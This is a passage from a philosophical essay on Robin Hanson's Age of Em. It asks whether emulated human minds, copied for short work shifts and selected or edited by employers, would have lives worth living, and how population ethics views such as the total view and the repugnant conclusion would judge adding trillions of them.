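If an interviewer questioned the 1,000 copies at the start of their shift, they would probably put themselves near the top of the ladder, because they all remember a life of holidays. If the interviewer asked Gallup's questions about the day before, the copies would report rest, laughter and enjoyment. No copy would describe a working day, because none lives to the day after one. The results would therefore be the same whether the work was pleasant or miserable.

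The copies use the scale properly, aren't being polite and haven't learned to want less, so their reports don't have the problems that affect poor people's reports. Their memories are accurate, but a thousand of them report the same holiday, which only one person took. Human memory is selective too, since people remember an experience mostly by its most intense moments and its end. But a poor farmer who says she is quite happy has at least lived through her own working days.

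Researchers could avoid the problem by questioning copies at random moments during the shift, as Bryson and MacKerron's app did with people. They could also ask whether a copy would rather skip the shift, as Killingsworth and colleagues asked people about their daily activities.

How pleasant the work is would matter far more for the copies than for a human worker, whose evenings can make up for unpleasant work. Sixteen hours of leisure can't make up for 12,000 hours of unpleasant work. Whether the copies' lives are worth living therefore depends almost entirely on whether an hour of work is good or bad for them, and existing research on mood doesn't settle that.

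The copies' work may feel better than ordinary work because they start rested and never have to work through a tiring week. Alexander suggests that an employer could let a surgeon sleep for one night, copy her, and replace each copy with another well-rested one as soon as it got tired. He also imagines copies working cheerfully because their lives have been so pleasant. But people often get through a dull shift by looking forward to the evening, which these copies would not have.

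### Counting the lives

Hanson's modest conclusion is about most emulations' lives, so it matters how many lives the arrangement contains. Every sensible way of counting them supports his conclusion if an hour of work is worth +1, but different ways give very different answers if it is worth −1.

- If a copy's life starts when she is copied, each copy lives for 12 hours and has a total of −12. Of the 1,001 people alive that day, 1,000 have lives that are not worth living.
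- If her life also includes the past she remembers, 20 years of holidays give her about +233,600, and the last 12 hours make almost no difference. Everyone has a life worth living.
- If the original and all her copies share a single life, that life gets worse by 11,968 every day, although the only member who continues remembers it as wonderful.

Counting the remembered past is the least convincing of these ways to judge whether the copies' existence is good, because those 20 years would have happened even if nobody had copied the original this morning. Each additional copy adds 12 hours of experience, all spent working.

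The other two ways of counting give the same total but divide it among different numbers of lives. A hedonist who cares about the sum can therefore leave the question of identity unanswered, but someone who wants to know whether *most* lives are worth living must answer it. If a whole line counts as one life, "most emulations" means most lines, and there may be far fewer lines than copies.

### Death or a forgotten day

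Hanson compares a short-lived copy to someone at a party who has taken a drug that will keep him from remembering it the next day. Near the end of the evening, this person could see himself as a new creature who is about to die, or as someone who will be there tomorrow but won't remember tonight. Hanson predicts that emulations will take the second view, "not because it's philosophically correct" but because it helps them get along in a competitive world. According to the reading guide, Bostrom thinks that switching off a copy is in a sense killing a person.

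People who think survival means the continuation of memory and character can accept Hanson's comparison. The original still has everything the copy had that morning, including her skills, her marriage and her plans. The copy's end destroys only one day's memories, and people forget most of their days anyway.

But the party-goer wakes up with the same brain that went to the party, whereas the original never did the copy's work. She was at the beach while the copy drafted contracts. By the afternoon they have had different experiences and could disagree with each other. When the copy's shift ends, her experiences stop. Someone very like her will have a nice day tomorrow, but that was going to happen anyway, and it is hard to see why it should count as the copy's own future. The comparison also ignores the number of copies. On the morning of the copying, 1,001 people remember going to bed the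 night before, and only one of them will have another day off.

On either view, how the worker feels during the shift still matters. Twelve miserable hours are no less miserable if nobody remembers them, which is why a patient who will forget an operation still has a good reason to want an anaesthetic.

If a copy's end amounts only to forgetting, judging whether her life is worth living requires little beyond her welfare during the hours she runs. Her wish to see her husband tonight is fulfilled when the original sees him, and a long friendship with someone can be part of both their lives.

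If ending the copy is death, she loses whatever she could have had by continuing. That loss may be a serious reason not to end her, but it doesn't make a good day bad, so her life could still be worth living in the sense that Hanson needs. The day is more likely to have negative value on a desire account, because the copy would die with nearly everything she wanted undone. An objective list theorist would also question how much friendship or achievement fits into 12 hours.

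For a hedonist, whether ending a copy counts as death matters mainly because the copy may dread it. A copy who is terrified all afternoon has a bad day, and a calm one may have a good day, whether or not they are really about to die. Hanson expects employers to copy whole teams, who would work together and then end or retire together, because people get annoyed with colleagues who have forgotten what they told them. Company might also make the end less frightening.

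Anders Sandberg, in *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, suggests looking for the smallest changes to Hanson's assumptions that would greatly change the outcome, and asks what it would take "to make lives precious". For short-lived copies, one such change might be that work experience is more valuable than Hanson assumes. Hanson estimates that using these copies cuts costs by a factor of two or three, but the employer loses whatever they learn. A reader on Econlib imagined switching on an emulated chef to invent one recipe and then switching it off. Hanson replied that in many jobs workers learn useful things over time about customers, tools and suppliers. Employers would have a reason to keep workers running wherever that experience made them two or three times as productive.

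A participant in the reading group proposed another possibility, merging memories, which Hanson's main scenario rules out. If memories were merged, the original would remember the shifts as well as the holidays, so an interviewer could ask her what the work was like.

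## Whether competition would favour happy workers

Whether an hour of work feels good or bad depends partly on who is doing it. The same contract may bore one lawyer and absorb another, and an employer of emulations could choose which of them to copy a million times. The emulated workforce would not be a random sample of humanity, because employers would make the most copies of the people who earn the most per dollar of running cost. If those people enjoy working, the typical emulation would too.

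Employers could also edit the people they copied. Bostrom (2017), in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an extract from *Superintelligence*, argues that an emulation's mood would be easy to adjust with the digital equivalent of drugs or brain surgery. In a lightly regulated economy, owners would pick whichever mood brought in the most money. Emulations' happiness would then depend mainly on which moods are most productive, and much less on their hours or surroundings.

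### How selection could magnify a weak link

Among ordinary workers, satisfaction and productivity are only weakly related. In 2001 Timothy Judge and colleagues combined 312 samples, with more than 54,000 workers in total, and found an average correlation of 0.18 between job satisfaction and job performance, or 0.30 after correcting for measurement error. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.)

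But employers would choose such extreme performers that even a weak relationship could matter a lot. If happiness and productivity both follow bell curves and have a simple straight-line relationship, the average happiness of the people employers select is:

H = r × z

Here z and H are how many standard deviations these people are above the human average in productivity and in happiness, and r is the correlation between the two. Hanson's 1,000 most productive people would be about one in 8 million of the world's population, which puts them slightly more than 5 standard deviations above average in productivity. If r is 0.2, they would be about 1 standard deviation happier than average, or two steps on the ladder if a standard deviation is two steps. About 15 per cent of them would still be less happy than the average person. If r is −0.2, they would be about two steps less happy than average.

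Nobody has measured whether the relationship found among ordinary workers holds for the most productive people in the world. The correlation may also exist for a reason that wouldn't apply to emulations. People who do well at work tend to get praise, promotion and higher pay, which may be why they are more satisfied. An emulation who worked brilliantly might get little of this if all her colleagues were just as good. So it matters whether happiness itself makes people work better.

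### The case that happy workers would win

Andrew Oswald, Eugenio Proto and Daniel Sgroi tested whether happiness makes people more productive in *Happiness and Productivity* (2015). They gave British university students ten minutes to add up sets of five two-digit numbers and paid them for each correct answer. Before the task, some students watched a comedy clip or received free chocolate, fruit and drinks. Across three experiments, these students were about 12 per cent more productive than the others. They attempted more sums but did not get a higher share of them right. In a separate comparison, students who had suffered a bereavement or a serious illness in the family were less happy and less productive.

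*Does Employee Happiness Have an Impact on Productivity?* (2024), by Clément Bellet, Jan-Emmanuel De Neve and George Ward, reports a similar effect in real jobs. Every week for six months, the researchers asked roughly 1,800 sales staff at British Telecom's 11 call centres how happy they were, and compared the answers with sales records. Since good sales may also cheer people up, they used changes in mood caused by local weather. Customers rang from all over the country, so rain outside a call centre should not have changed what they wanted to buy. The researchers estimated that a one-point rise in happiness, on a scale from 0 to 10, increased weekly sales by about 12 per cent. Happier staff didn't work longer hours, but they made more calls per hour and turned more of them into sales. The estimate would be too high if gloomy weather also reduced sales in other ways, such as by making staff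 sleepy or distracted.

A 12 per cent advantage could be decisive in an economy where wages barely exceed running costs. If a cheerful lawyer drafts 12 per cent more contracts than a gloomy copy of her on the same hardware, nobody would pay to run the gloomy one. The effect of a comedy clip wears off in humans, but an employer could show the lawyer the clip once and make every copy from her while she is still amused.

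People who enjoy their work may also be cheaper to employ because they need less time off. Suppose two equally skilled lawyers are awake 16 hours a day and cost 10 dollars per waking hour. One happily works 12 hours a day, while the other needs more leisure and works 10. An hour of work costs about 13 dollars from the first lawyer and 16 dollars from the second, so employers would copy the first.

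Alexander accepts much of this in his *Book Review*. He thinks that emulations without leisure would mostly be copies of people who like working hard and don't miss having time off, and he concedes that a utilitarian would struggle to object to a world of people happily working 18 hours a day. He dislikes that world because it lacks other things he values. Bostrom writes that the emulation economy could be close to paradise if "joyful eagerness" turns out to be the most productive state in most jobs.

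### Moods outside the usual range

These studies compare moods that people often have. They suggest that a student who has just laughed at a comedian will do more sums than one who hasn't, but they can't show which of all the moods a brain could have is the most productive. Suppose output rises steadily as mood goes from 4 to 7 on some scale, and researchers have no observations outside that range. The most productive mood might be 7 or 10, or it might be one that few people have ever experienced for long, such as an intense and narrow fear of making mistakes. Employers who could test thousands of edits on copies of the same worker would soon try moods outside the range studied.

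The effect may also depend on the job, since customers can hear a salesman's cheerfulness over the phone but clients can't tell from a contract how the lawyer felt while drafting it. Even where happier workers are always more productive, technical limits or side effects might stop employers from raising mood very far. A worker whose mood is at 4 may be more productive than one at 3 and still be below neutral.

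Bostrom considers an evolutionary argument that a moderately happy mood might be useful to emulations. Most people in most countries call themselves quite or very happy, so such a mood has presumably been useful to human minds. He finds the argument weak because what helped hunter-gatherers may not help edited minds in virtual offices. Cheerfulness may have evolved partly to show other people that one was healthy and well liked. If so, humans may be more cheerful than their work requires, and employers might find that happy workers waste energy on fanciful ideas, while sullen or anxious workers make fewer mistakes. Bostrom doesn't predict this, but he says nobody knows that it's false.

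Caplan thinks that fear would work well on emulations who can't quit. In his second Econlib post on *The Age of Em*, he adds that threats failed in the past partly because slave owners didn't know how much each worker could do. An owner who threatened to execute everyone below the 90th percentile would have to kill nine workers in ten. An owner of many copies of the same few people would know what each worker could do and could set a target just within reach.

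This is a good argument about setting targets, but it doesn't show that frightened people do better work. Stalin's nuclear scientists, his main example, may also have cared about their country or enjoyed the physics. The students who worked faster after watching a comedy clip, without any threat, are at least weak evidence against him. Employers of emulations could easily test this by frightening some copies and amusing others, and selection would then favour whichever method worked better.

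### Wanting to live without being happy

Armstrong worries about emulations who love life but are unhappy. Emulations who didn't want to go on living would refuse to make copies or would stop working, so they would soon be rare. Copies of an emulation who badly wanted to live and would accept any wage that kept her running could fill the market, whether or not they enjoyed anything.

Four invented workers illustrate the problem:

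| Worker | Feeling during work | Wants to keep running | Hours worked in a 16-hour day | Likely number of copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiast | Pleasant | Yes | 12 | Many |
| Unhappy striver | Unpleasant | Yes | 12 | Many |
| Happy idler | Pleasant | Yes | 6 | Few |
| Unhappy quitter | Unpleasant | No | 0 | None |

Letting emulations refuse to be copied would remove quitters, and competition would remove most idlers, but neither would remove strivers, who are driven but don't enjoy the work. Employers would have reason to prefer an enthusiast only if enjoying the work made her more productive than an equally driven striver. The studies of students and sales staff suggest that it might, but a striver could make up the difference through anxiety or ambition.

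Most unedited humans who are eager to work enjoy it at least somewhat, so early emulations might include many more enthusiasts than strivers. Editing makes Armstrong's case more worrying. A brain can want something without liking it, so an employer might find a way to directly strengthen an emulation's drive to work, and would have no commercial reason to check whether its enjoyment had increased too.

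### Docile workaholics

In his first Econlib post on the book, Caplan asks why employers wouldn't mostly copy the most "robot-like" humans, the "humble workaholics with minimal personal life". He says emulations would then be so unlike ordinary people that most of Hanson's detailed predictions would be roughly the opposite of the truth.

Hanson writes in *Caplan Debate Status* that he can find no rationale for emulations so docile that they lack human-like personalities. He argues in *Alexander on Age of Em* that workers who attend only to their immediate tasks often lose out to those who build relationships and handle office politics. A participant in the *Superintelligence* reading group argued that workers on near-subsistence wages have little to give up, so an employer would gain little by selecting people who are eager to donate what they earn.

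Employers might still value docile workers because they need less supervision and are less likely to threaten the low-wage economy by organising for higher pay. Caplan's prediction therefore seems plausible for routine work, while Hanson's reply is stronger for jobs that require judgement or persuasion.

The effect of docility on happiness is less clear. A humble person with few friends may love her job, while a brilliant rebel may be miserable. One of Caplan's two worries also weakens the other, because an owner has little need to threaten workers who already serve without complaint. The main danger is that docile workers would put up with conditions that other people would refuse, and that nobody would hear about it.

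### Whether play would survive

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) describes a scenario he calls "All-Work-And-No-Fun". People now spend much of their time on humour, games, art, friendship and other things they enjoy for their own sake, because inclinations towards these activities helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. Among emulations, the most successful workers might instead be those who do dull, repetitive work without stopping. They could be conscious, but their lives would lack most of what makes human lives good.

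Play might survive because it advertises a person's qualities. Someone who can write a witty song is probably clever, and the song is hard to fake. Bostrom gives three reasons for doubt. Much display in nature serves to attract mates, but emulations could reproduce by copying. Employers could also check a worker's abilities directly, just as lenders today look at bank statements instead of expensive watches. And some display, such as the macho posturing that leads to gang violence, has little value in itself.

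Hanson answers this kind of worry in *Play Will Persist*. Foragers and farmers lived near subsistence in competitive conditions, and they still joked, sang and told stories. Play also occurs in birds, turtles, fish and some invertebrates, even though it can take a lot of energy and be very dangerous. Young animals use an estimated 2 to 15 per cent of their daily calories on it, and one researcher saw sea lions kill 26 seal pups, 22 of which had been playing just beforehand. Hanson infers that such a widespread habit must have large benefits to outweigh the energy and danger. It lets animals practise skills and discover new ones, and it helps people build trust and settle status. Emulations would still need to do these things, so he has little doubt that early ones would play nearly as much as typical humans in history.

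His argument makes it unlikely that play would disappear completely, at least at first, but it is less informative about how much would remain. The research he quotes also reports that playful animals tend to have adequate or abundant food, and that many groups of animals have reduced or lost play. A forager who has caught enough to eat may gain little by hunting for longer, whereas an emulated lawyer could usually earn more by drafting another contract. Copying could also reduce the need for play. If a team of emulations learns to trust each other during one evening of games, an employer can make a thousand copies of the team that already have that trust.

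The same problem arises with Hanson's defence of breaks. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, he says that breaks make even motivated people more productive, and that a wandering mind may notice hidden problems and opportunities. In a passage of *The Age of Em* that Alexander quotes, Hanson estimates that mental performance falls by about 0.1 per cent a minute during work and recovers by about 1 per cent a minute during rest, so a worker would need to rest for roughly a tenth of the day. But an employer could replace a tired copy with a fresh one instead of letting it rest. Breaks and play seem most likely to survive for workers who continue for years and build up experience that employers want to keep.

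### Whether consciousness would survive

In another of Bostrom's 2004 scenarios, emulations gradually hand over parts of their thinking to specialists. An emulation rents an arithmetic module to do her accounts, then a language module to express her thoughts, then an executive module to make decisions about her life. More efficient competitors drive out those who prefer to do their own thinking. Eventually there may be no conscious minds left. Bostrom allows that abilities might work best in bundles about the size of a human mind, but he sees no strong reason to be confident of it.

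Alexander reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. He imagines workers who are always on something like Adderall, a stimulant that helps people concentrate, and who can't let their minds wander even if they want to. He isn't sure what it would mean for them to be conscious, because "they're not doing anything interesting with the consciousness". Hanson objects that Alexander seems to find value only in leisure, even though Alexander works full-time as a psychiatrist and also writes long essays.

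Alexander's reason for doubting that these workers would be conscious is weak. A person who thinks about nothing but the next item on an assembly line still has experiences, and those experiences may be very unpleasant. Bostrom's scenario gives a better reason for doubt because the brain's organisation changes, not just the worker's thoughts. Once enough of the original brain is gone, the system may no longer be an emulation in the sense used here.

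A reader of Caplan's first post suggested that engineers could keep the intellect and remove the self-awareness. Hanson replied that nobody knows of a part of the brain whose removal would do this and leave the rest working. The reader answered that people who could emulate a whole brain would probably understand it much better than anyone does today.

On a hedonist account, the life of a worker who isn't conscious is neither good nor bad for her. The loss of consciousness would therefore reduce the number of lives worth living without adding any bad ones. Bostrom considers this a catastrophe, because a rich civilisation would have nobody to benefit from it. The loss would still be less bad than keeping trillions of miserable workers conscious.

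He thinks only a worldwide authority could reliably prevent such outcomes. It might tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that keep the ability to enjoy life. A single country that did this would become less productive, and others that put output first would outgrow it.

### What an emulation's own answer would be worth

Asking emulations how happy they were might not show how they felt. Employers would have chosen and perhaps edited them, and whatever changes what a mind says about its life might not change how it feels.

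Suppose, as an invented example, that 500 of 1,000 workers have lives worth living and 500 do not. Ninety per cent of those with good lives say they are happy, and so do 30 per cent of those with bad lives. Of the 600 workers who say they are happy, 450 have good lives, so a worker who says she is happy has a 75 per cent chance of having a good life. Now suppose that customers dislike gloomy staff, and the employer edits everyone to sound happy without changing how anyone feels. All 1,000 workers then say they are happy, but only 500 have good lives, so the chance falls to 50 per cent and the answers no longer help to identify who has a good life.

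An employer who tried many edits and kept those that reduced complaints could hide a worker's unhappiness without meaning to. Some edits would make her feel better, while others would make her less able to notice that she was unhappy, or less inclined to mention it. Both kinds would look equally successful to him. Ordinary training could have the same effect if employers made fewer copies of workers who complained.

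Selection would weaken the survey evidence even if nobody edited anything. When interviewers question 2,000 Nigerians, one person's habit of exaggerating has almost no effect on the result. If they questioned 2,000 recent copies of the same lawyer, most of the copies would share the lawyer's habits. Researchers might learn little more from surveying a trillion emulations copied from 1,000 people than from surveying those 1,000 people in similar conditions. Employers may also have favoured people who sound more cheerful than they feel.

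Nobody designs poor farmers to give the answers an employer wants to hear, although human reports are imperfect too and evolution may have made people sound cheerful. Farmers also differ from one another, and researchers can compare their answers with what they do. An edited emulation's behaviour might be no more trustworthy than her words, because an edit that increased her drive to work could also make her turn down a holiday she would have enjoyed.

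### Comparing copies and looking inside the brain

Researchers could study emulations in some ways that they can't study humans. They could have an edited worker and a saved copy of her from before any editing do the same shift. If the unedited worker said the shift was miserable and the edited one said it was delightful, the edit must have changed either the experience or the report. If the technology allowed it, researchers could then reverse the edit while keeping the edited worker's memory of the shift, and ask her what it had been like.

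Bostrom suggests something similar to protect against unwanted changes. Before altering her own mind, an emulation could make a copy of herself and give it the power to reverse the alteration if it judged that she had changed for the worse. The copy would be a useful judge because it would share her original values and have no edit of its own to defend. However, it might disapprove of a change that made her happier, just as a keen novelist might be horrified to learn that she would become a contented accountant. Her memory of the shift could also change when the edit was removed.

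Researchers could also inspect the brain itself. An emulation's hardware would hold a complete record of her neural activity, which no brain scanner can provide for a human. If an edit changed only her speech circuits, and activity in her pain circuits stayed the same, her cheerful answers would be suspect. Researchers could also give one copy a simulated painkiller and see what changed. In a 2000 study, T. C. Danbury and colleagues offered lame and healthy chickens feed with and without a painkiller. The lame birds ate more of the drugged feed, and the lamer they were, the more of it they ate, which suggested that they were in pain. Similarly, if an emulation said that nothing hurt but worked or slept quite differently after a painkiller, the change might reveal that she had been in pain.

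Inspection would work best for lightly edited emulations. Scientists must first learn which brain activity goes with enjoyment by studying people or animals whose reports or behaviour they trust. The more an edited brain differs from those cases, the less confidently they can judge whether its activity indicates enjoyment. They would also need access to the workers, and an owner who profited from silencing complaints might refuse it.

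### What experts expect for digital minds

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) is the one survey of what experts expect for the welfare of conscious computer systems in general. In February and March 2025, 67 researchers, forecasters and other specialists answered its questions. Fifty-two of them rated the combined welfare they expected for all digital minds ten years after the first one appeared, on a scale from 1 (strongly negative) through 4 (roughly neutral) to 7 (strongly positive). The median was 5 and the mean was 4.4, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Twenty per cent expected a negative balance.

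The hopeful experts thought that developers might design digital minds to be happy, or that such minds might be able to change themselves to avoid suffering. They also suggested that happier minds might be more productive, the same argument that supports hope for emulations. The pessimists mentioned neglect, monotonous tasks, a lack of legal protection and possible suffering during training. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who think digital minds are likely or important. The question was also about combined welfare, so a positive answer doesn't imply that most digital minds would have lives worth living.

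Respondents also had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, rather than an emulation. The experts considered brain simulations the most likely kind of system to be capable of experience in principle, but they expected machine-learning systems to come first. An emulation would start with a human's capacity for pleasure and pain, and with human reasons for working. Nobody knows whether a conscious machine-learning system would have anything similar, so the experts' mild optimism about such systems is very weak evidence about how emulations would feel.

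## Adding up very many lives that are barely worth living

Suppose that most emulations have lives barely worth living. Hanson's strong conclusion is that adding them makes the future better. Whether it does depends on how the value of a population relates to the welfare of the people in it. Philosophers disagree about this, and their disagreement matters most when a great many people each have very little welfare.

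### Four views of the same future

Imagine a future with ten billion humans who each have a lifetime welfare of +50. Now imagine another with the same humans, living just as well, plus ten trillion emulations with a lifetime welfare of +0.5 each. (These are invented figures.) Greaves, in *Population axiology*, gives formulas for three common ways of ranking such futures:

- Total view: V = n × A
- Average view: V = A
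- Critical-level view: V = n × (A − c)

Here V is the value of a future, n is the number of people who ever live in it, A is their average lifetime welfare, and c is a fixed critical level, which supporters of the critical-level view set above zero. On the total view, an extra life adds its full welfare to V, while on the critical-level view it adds its welfare minus c. A life with welfare between zero and c therefore makes the world worse on the critical-level view, even though it is good for the person living it.

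Other people think creating someone with a good life benefits no one, because she would not otherwise have existed to miss it. On this view, her existence makes the world neither better nor worse.

| View | Humans only | Humans and emulations | Effect of adding the emulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.5 trillion | 5.5 trillion | Better |
| Average | 50 | 0.55 | Worse |
| Critical level of 2 | 0.48 trillion | −14.5 trillion | Worse |
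| Good lives benefit no one | No score | No score | Neither |

So Hanson's strong conclusion follows on the total view, but on the other views only if the critical level is below 0.5. Those other views are hard to accept for different reasons.

On the average view, adding the emulations makes things much worse, although no human loses anything and every emulation has a life that is good for her. Adding a billion emulations at −100 each instead would lower the average only to about 36, so the average view implies that it would be better to create a billion wretched emulations than ten trillion mildly contented ones. Philosophers call this the sadistic conclusion. The average also includes everyone who has ever lived, so whether it would be good to create an emulation depends partly on how well people lived in ancient Egypt.

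The critical-level view has a sadistic conclusion too. With c at 2, the ten trillion contented emulations lower the value of the future by 15 trillion, while a hundred billion emulations at −100 would lower it by only 10.2 trillion. Lowering c makes this less extreme, but if c is very low, enough people living just above it would be better than any number of very happy people. If c is high, a life just above it may be fairly good, but the view then counts more of the lives that are good for the people living them as making the world worse.

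The view that creating a good life benefits no one fits Jan Narveson's remark that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. John Broome pointed out a problem with this neutrality. Suppose someone could create the same emulation with a welfare of either +0.5 or +50. If both options are exactly as good as not creating her, they must be as good as each other, which is plainly false. Treating futures with different people as impossible to compare would avoid this problem, but then we couldn't even say that it would be worse to add a person whose arrival turned everyone else's bliss into misery.

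On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander settles on the rule that it is wrong to create people whose lives are below zero but morally neutral to create people whose lives are above it. This doesn't answer Broome. Under this rule, every bad emulated life would count against Hanson's future, but even trillions of good ones would not count in its favour.

### The repugnant conclusion

On the total view, the emulations alone would be better than the humans alone, because ten trillion lives at +0.5 add up to 5 trillion, ten times the humans' total. Derek Parfit called this kind of result the repugnant conclusion. In his 1984 version, for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger imaginable population whose members have lives barely worth living would be better, other things being equal. According to *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value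 Imprecision*, Henry Sidgwick noticed this implication of total utilitarianism in 1874.

Hanson's future looks a lot like Parfit's larger population. *Dulling the Bite of Mere Addition* gives the example of 100 people on an island full of fruit trees. Adding one more person seems better, even if the others get slightly less, and so does adding another, until everyone has barely enough. According to the essay, many people find this outcome repugnant, but Hanson does not.

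However, Hanson's emulations would join the well-off humans and need not replace them. Alexander says the conclusion repels him because people have to be sadder and poorer to make room for more people, not because the resulting lives are especially bad. If the humans keep everything they have, his complaint mostly doesn't apply.

Hanson expects humans to live well on their investments, but Bostrom, quoted in *Superintelligence 18*, thinks most of them might be "idle rentiers" with tiny savings and very low incomes. If humans' welfare fell from +50 to +5, their total welfare would fall by 0.45 trillion, while the emulations would gain 5 trillion. Someone who supports the emulations only because they raise total welfare would have to accept that trade, which is much closer to the one Parfit found repugnant.

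Adding people without harming anyone can also be the first step in an argument for the repugnant conclusion itself. Tännsjö (2020), in *Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the Repugnant Conclusion*, defends an argument of this kind, which works as follows with invented numbers:

1. Start with ten billion people at 50.
2. Raise them all to 51 and add another ten billion people at 10. The original people are better off, and the new ones are glad to exist.
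3. Level everyone to 35. The better-off people lose 16 each, but the worse-off gain 25 each.
4. Raise these twenty billion people to 36, add twenty billion more at 5, and level everyone to 22.

Each step seems to be an improvement, and similar steps lead to an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. Someone who welcomes Hanson's emulations but rejects the repugnant conclusion therefore has to object to the levelling or to some later addition. Alexander finds the levelling hard to fault, because it means choosing between two possible worlds, not taking anything from people who have earned it. But he is more confident that the conclusion is bad than that all the steps are good, so he rejects the argument without knowing which step is wrong. That is a reasonable response to a long argument, but it leaves open where to stop.

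### Whether lives near zero are as bad as they sound

Tännsjö thinks the repugnant conclusion is true and that people resist it partly because they wrongly picture lives barely worth living as close to misery. He suggests such lives may be like ordinary ones in well-run countries. A person might be asleep for a third of her life, anxious, lovesick or grieving for another third, and quite happy for the rest, and end up at +1, just above zero.

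He also asks readers to compare billions upon billions of people like this with ten billion blue whales that are never hungry or worried and each accumulate +1,000 over eighty years of swallowing krill. Few people would find it obvious that the whales' world is better. He argues that if the conclusion were repugnant in itself, it would still seem repugnant in this example.

The example is effective, but many people probably hesitate because they think a human life contains things that a whale's doesn't. Parfit came to think the larger population is hard to accept partly because it has lost most of the best things in life. He imagined Muzak replacing Mozart, and potatoes replacing good food. Tännsjö answers that the best things could exist in both worlds, though people in the larger one would have to work much harder for them. In Hanson's future the best things could certainly survive, since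 humans would still have concert halls and emulations could at least hear Mozart cheaply.

Tännsjö's defence creates a difficulty for Hanson, however. If an ordinary life in a well-run country is only just above zero, many lives in much poorer places are probably below it. Tännsjö himself says that perhaps many ordinary lives are not worth living. Hanson needs the zero point to be low enough for most people near subsistence to be above it. But then a life at +0.5 may be quite grim, and the repugnant conclusion seems repugnant again.

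People may also misjudge the comparison because they can't imagine very large numbers, or because they ask which world they would prefer to live in. Asking that is clearly a mistake, because someone is much less likely to exist at all if the population is small. Parfit (2016) rejects the explanation about numbers. He accepts that people underestimate what natural selection can do over millions of years because they can't imagine such large numbers. But he says that most people who reject the repugnant conclusion believe that no number of lives barely worth living would be better than many very good ones. If they believe that, imagining the number more vividly would make no difference.

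### The 2021 statement

In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), 29 philosophers, economists and other researchers agree that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion. As a group, they don't endorse the conclusion or the total view, and their reasons for agreeing differ. Some think the conclusion is true, while others doubt that the meaning of "a life worth living" is clear enough for anyone to assess the conclusion.

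Some philosophers rely on proofs that no theory can satisfy certain sets of attractive conditions. One such set requires a theory to avoid both the repugnant and sadistic conclusions and never treat inequality as good in itself. Even the average view can lead to something like the repugnant conclusion. Suppose that 100 trillion animals have already lived, each with a total welfare of zero, and that they count in the average. Adding ten billion humans at +50 raises the average to 0.005, but adding ten trillion emulations at +0.5 raises it to 0.045. So the average view also ranks the emulations above the humans, even though people often adopt it to avoid that result.

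Zuber and colleagues also suggest that the conclusion may never matter in practice, because the enormous population it requires may be impossible. This is reassuring about human populations, but much less so about minds that people can copy like files. If Hanson is right about the technology, people could actually face the choice.

Some readers objected that the statement offered signatures in place of arguments. In the comments on a forum post by Spears (2021), one of the signatories, a critic asked how anyone could know that there weren't 30 equally prominent people on the other side. Spears replied that the statement takes a substantive position in population ethics. The critic has a point, because most of the statement's arguments are summaries of older work. But the statement shows that many experts would not reject Hanson's strong conclusion just because it resembles Parfit's, and would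 want to know what is wrong with the reasoning behind it.

### How easily the total changes sign

A more practical problem for supporters of the total view is that when very many lives each have welfare close to zero, a small error in estimating that welfare can make an enormous loss look like an enormous gain.

Suppose that for one year the ten billion humans are at 7 on the ladder and the ten trillion emulations are at 3. If the neutral point is 2.9, the humans gain 41 billion points of welfare that year and the emulations gain 1 trillion. If it is 3.1, the humans gain 39 billion, but the emulations lose 1 trillion. Moving the neutral point by a fifth of a step hardly affects the humans' total, but it changes the combined total from positive to negative. Existing estimates of the neutral point differ by more than five steps.

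People often have to act without knowing whether the result will be good, as a supporter could reply, but here they would need to know the odds very precisely. If each emulated life has a 60 per cent chance of being worth +0.5 and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −0.6, its expected value is +0.06. If the chance of a good life is 54 per cent, the expected value is −0.006.

A few terrible lives can outweigh many good ones, as in the earlier case of the stolen copy, and the closer the good lives are to zero, the fewer it takes. If 95 per cent of the emulations are at +0.5 and the other 5 per cent are at −10, the average is:

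0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × (−10) = −0.025

Multiplied by ten trillion, this is a loss of 250 billion, which cancels half the humans' total of 500 billion. The total for the emulations is negative whenever more than about 4.8 per cent of them are at −10. If the bad lives are at −100, half a per cent is enough. If the good lives were at +5, a third of the population would have to be at −10 to cancel them out.

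All these totals assume that each copy counts separately. *Replication Ethics* (Kent, 2019) asks whether running the same conscious life N times would be N times as valuable as running it once, or whether it would add only one life, in an unusual way. The question applies directly only to copies with identical experiences from beginning to end, and Hanson's workers would soon diverge as they did different tasks. But if nearly identical lives also counted for less, ten trillion copies of about a thousand people could be worth much less than 5 trillion. The same discount would apply to suffering, where it is harder to accept, because few people would think that torturing a second identical copy does no further harm.

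### Extra weight for suffering

Many people think that preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) describes several versions of this belief, some much stricter than others.

Prioritarians think that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. They would rather help the emulations at −10 than make the contented majority slightly happier. A stricter view is that no amount of happiness elsewhere can make up for torture, so one tortured copy could outweigh ten trillion good lives. Others, including Epicureans and many Buddhists, have held that happiness is just the absence of suffering. An emulation's life would then be no better than no life at all, even if she never suffered, and any suffering would make it worse than no life.

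Even a small extra weight on pain could matter for lives near zero, depending on what they contain. Suppose two emulations each have a total of +0.5. One has a bland life with half a unit of pleasure and no pain, while the other has 100 units of pleasure and 99.5 of pain. If pain counts 1 per cent more than pleasure, the first total stays at +0.5, but the second falls to about −0.5. A life with many pleasures and many pains is therefore much more sensitive to the extra weight than a bland life with the same unweighted total.

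It is easy to count suffering twice here. If an hour of agony outweighs a month of pleasure, its score should already reflect that before anyone adds up the life. One of Alexander's readers suggests weighting pain this way, so that a life at zero contains many times more pleasure than pain. Under this weighting, fewer emulations may have lives worth living, which bears on Hanson's modest conclusion. Someone who thinks suffering matters beyond the harm it does to the sufferer can accept the modest conclusion and object only to the strong one.

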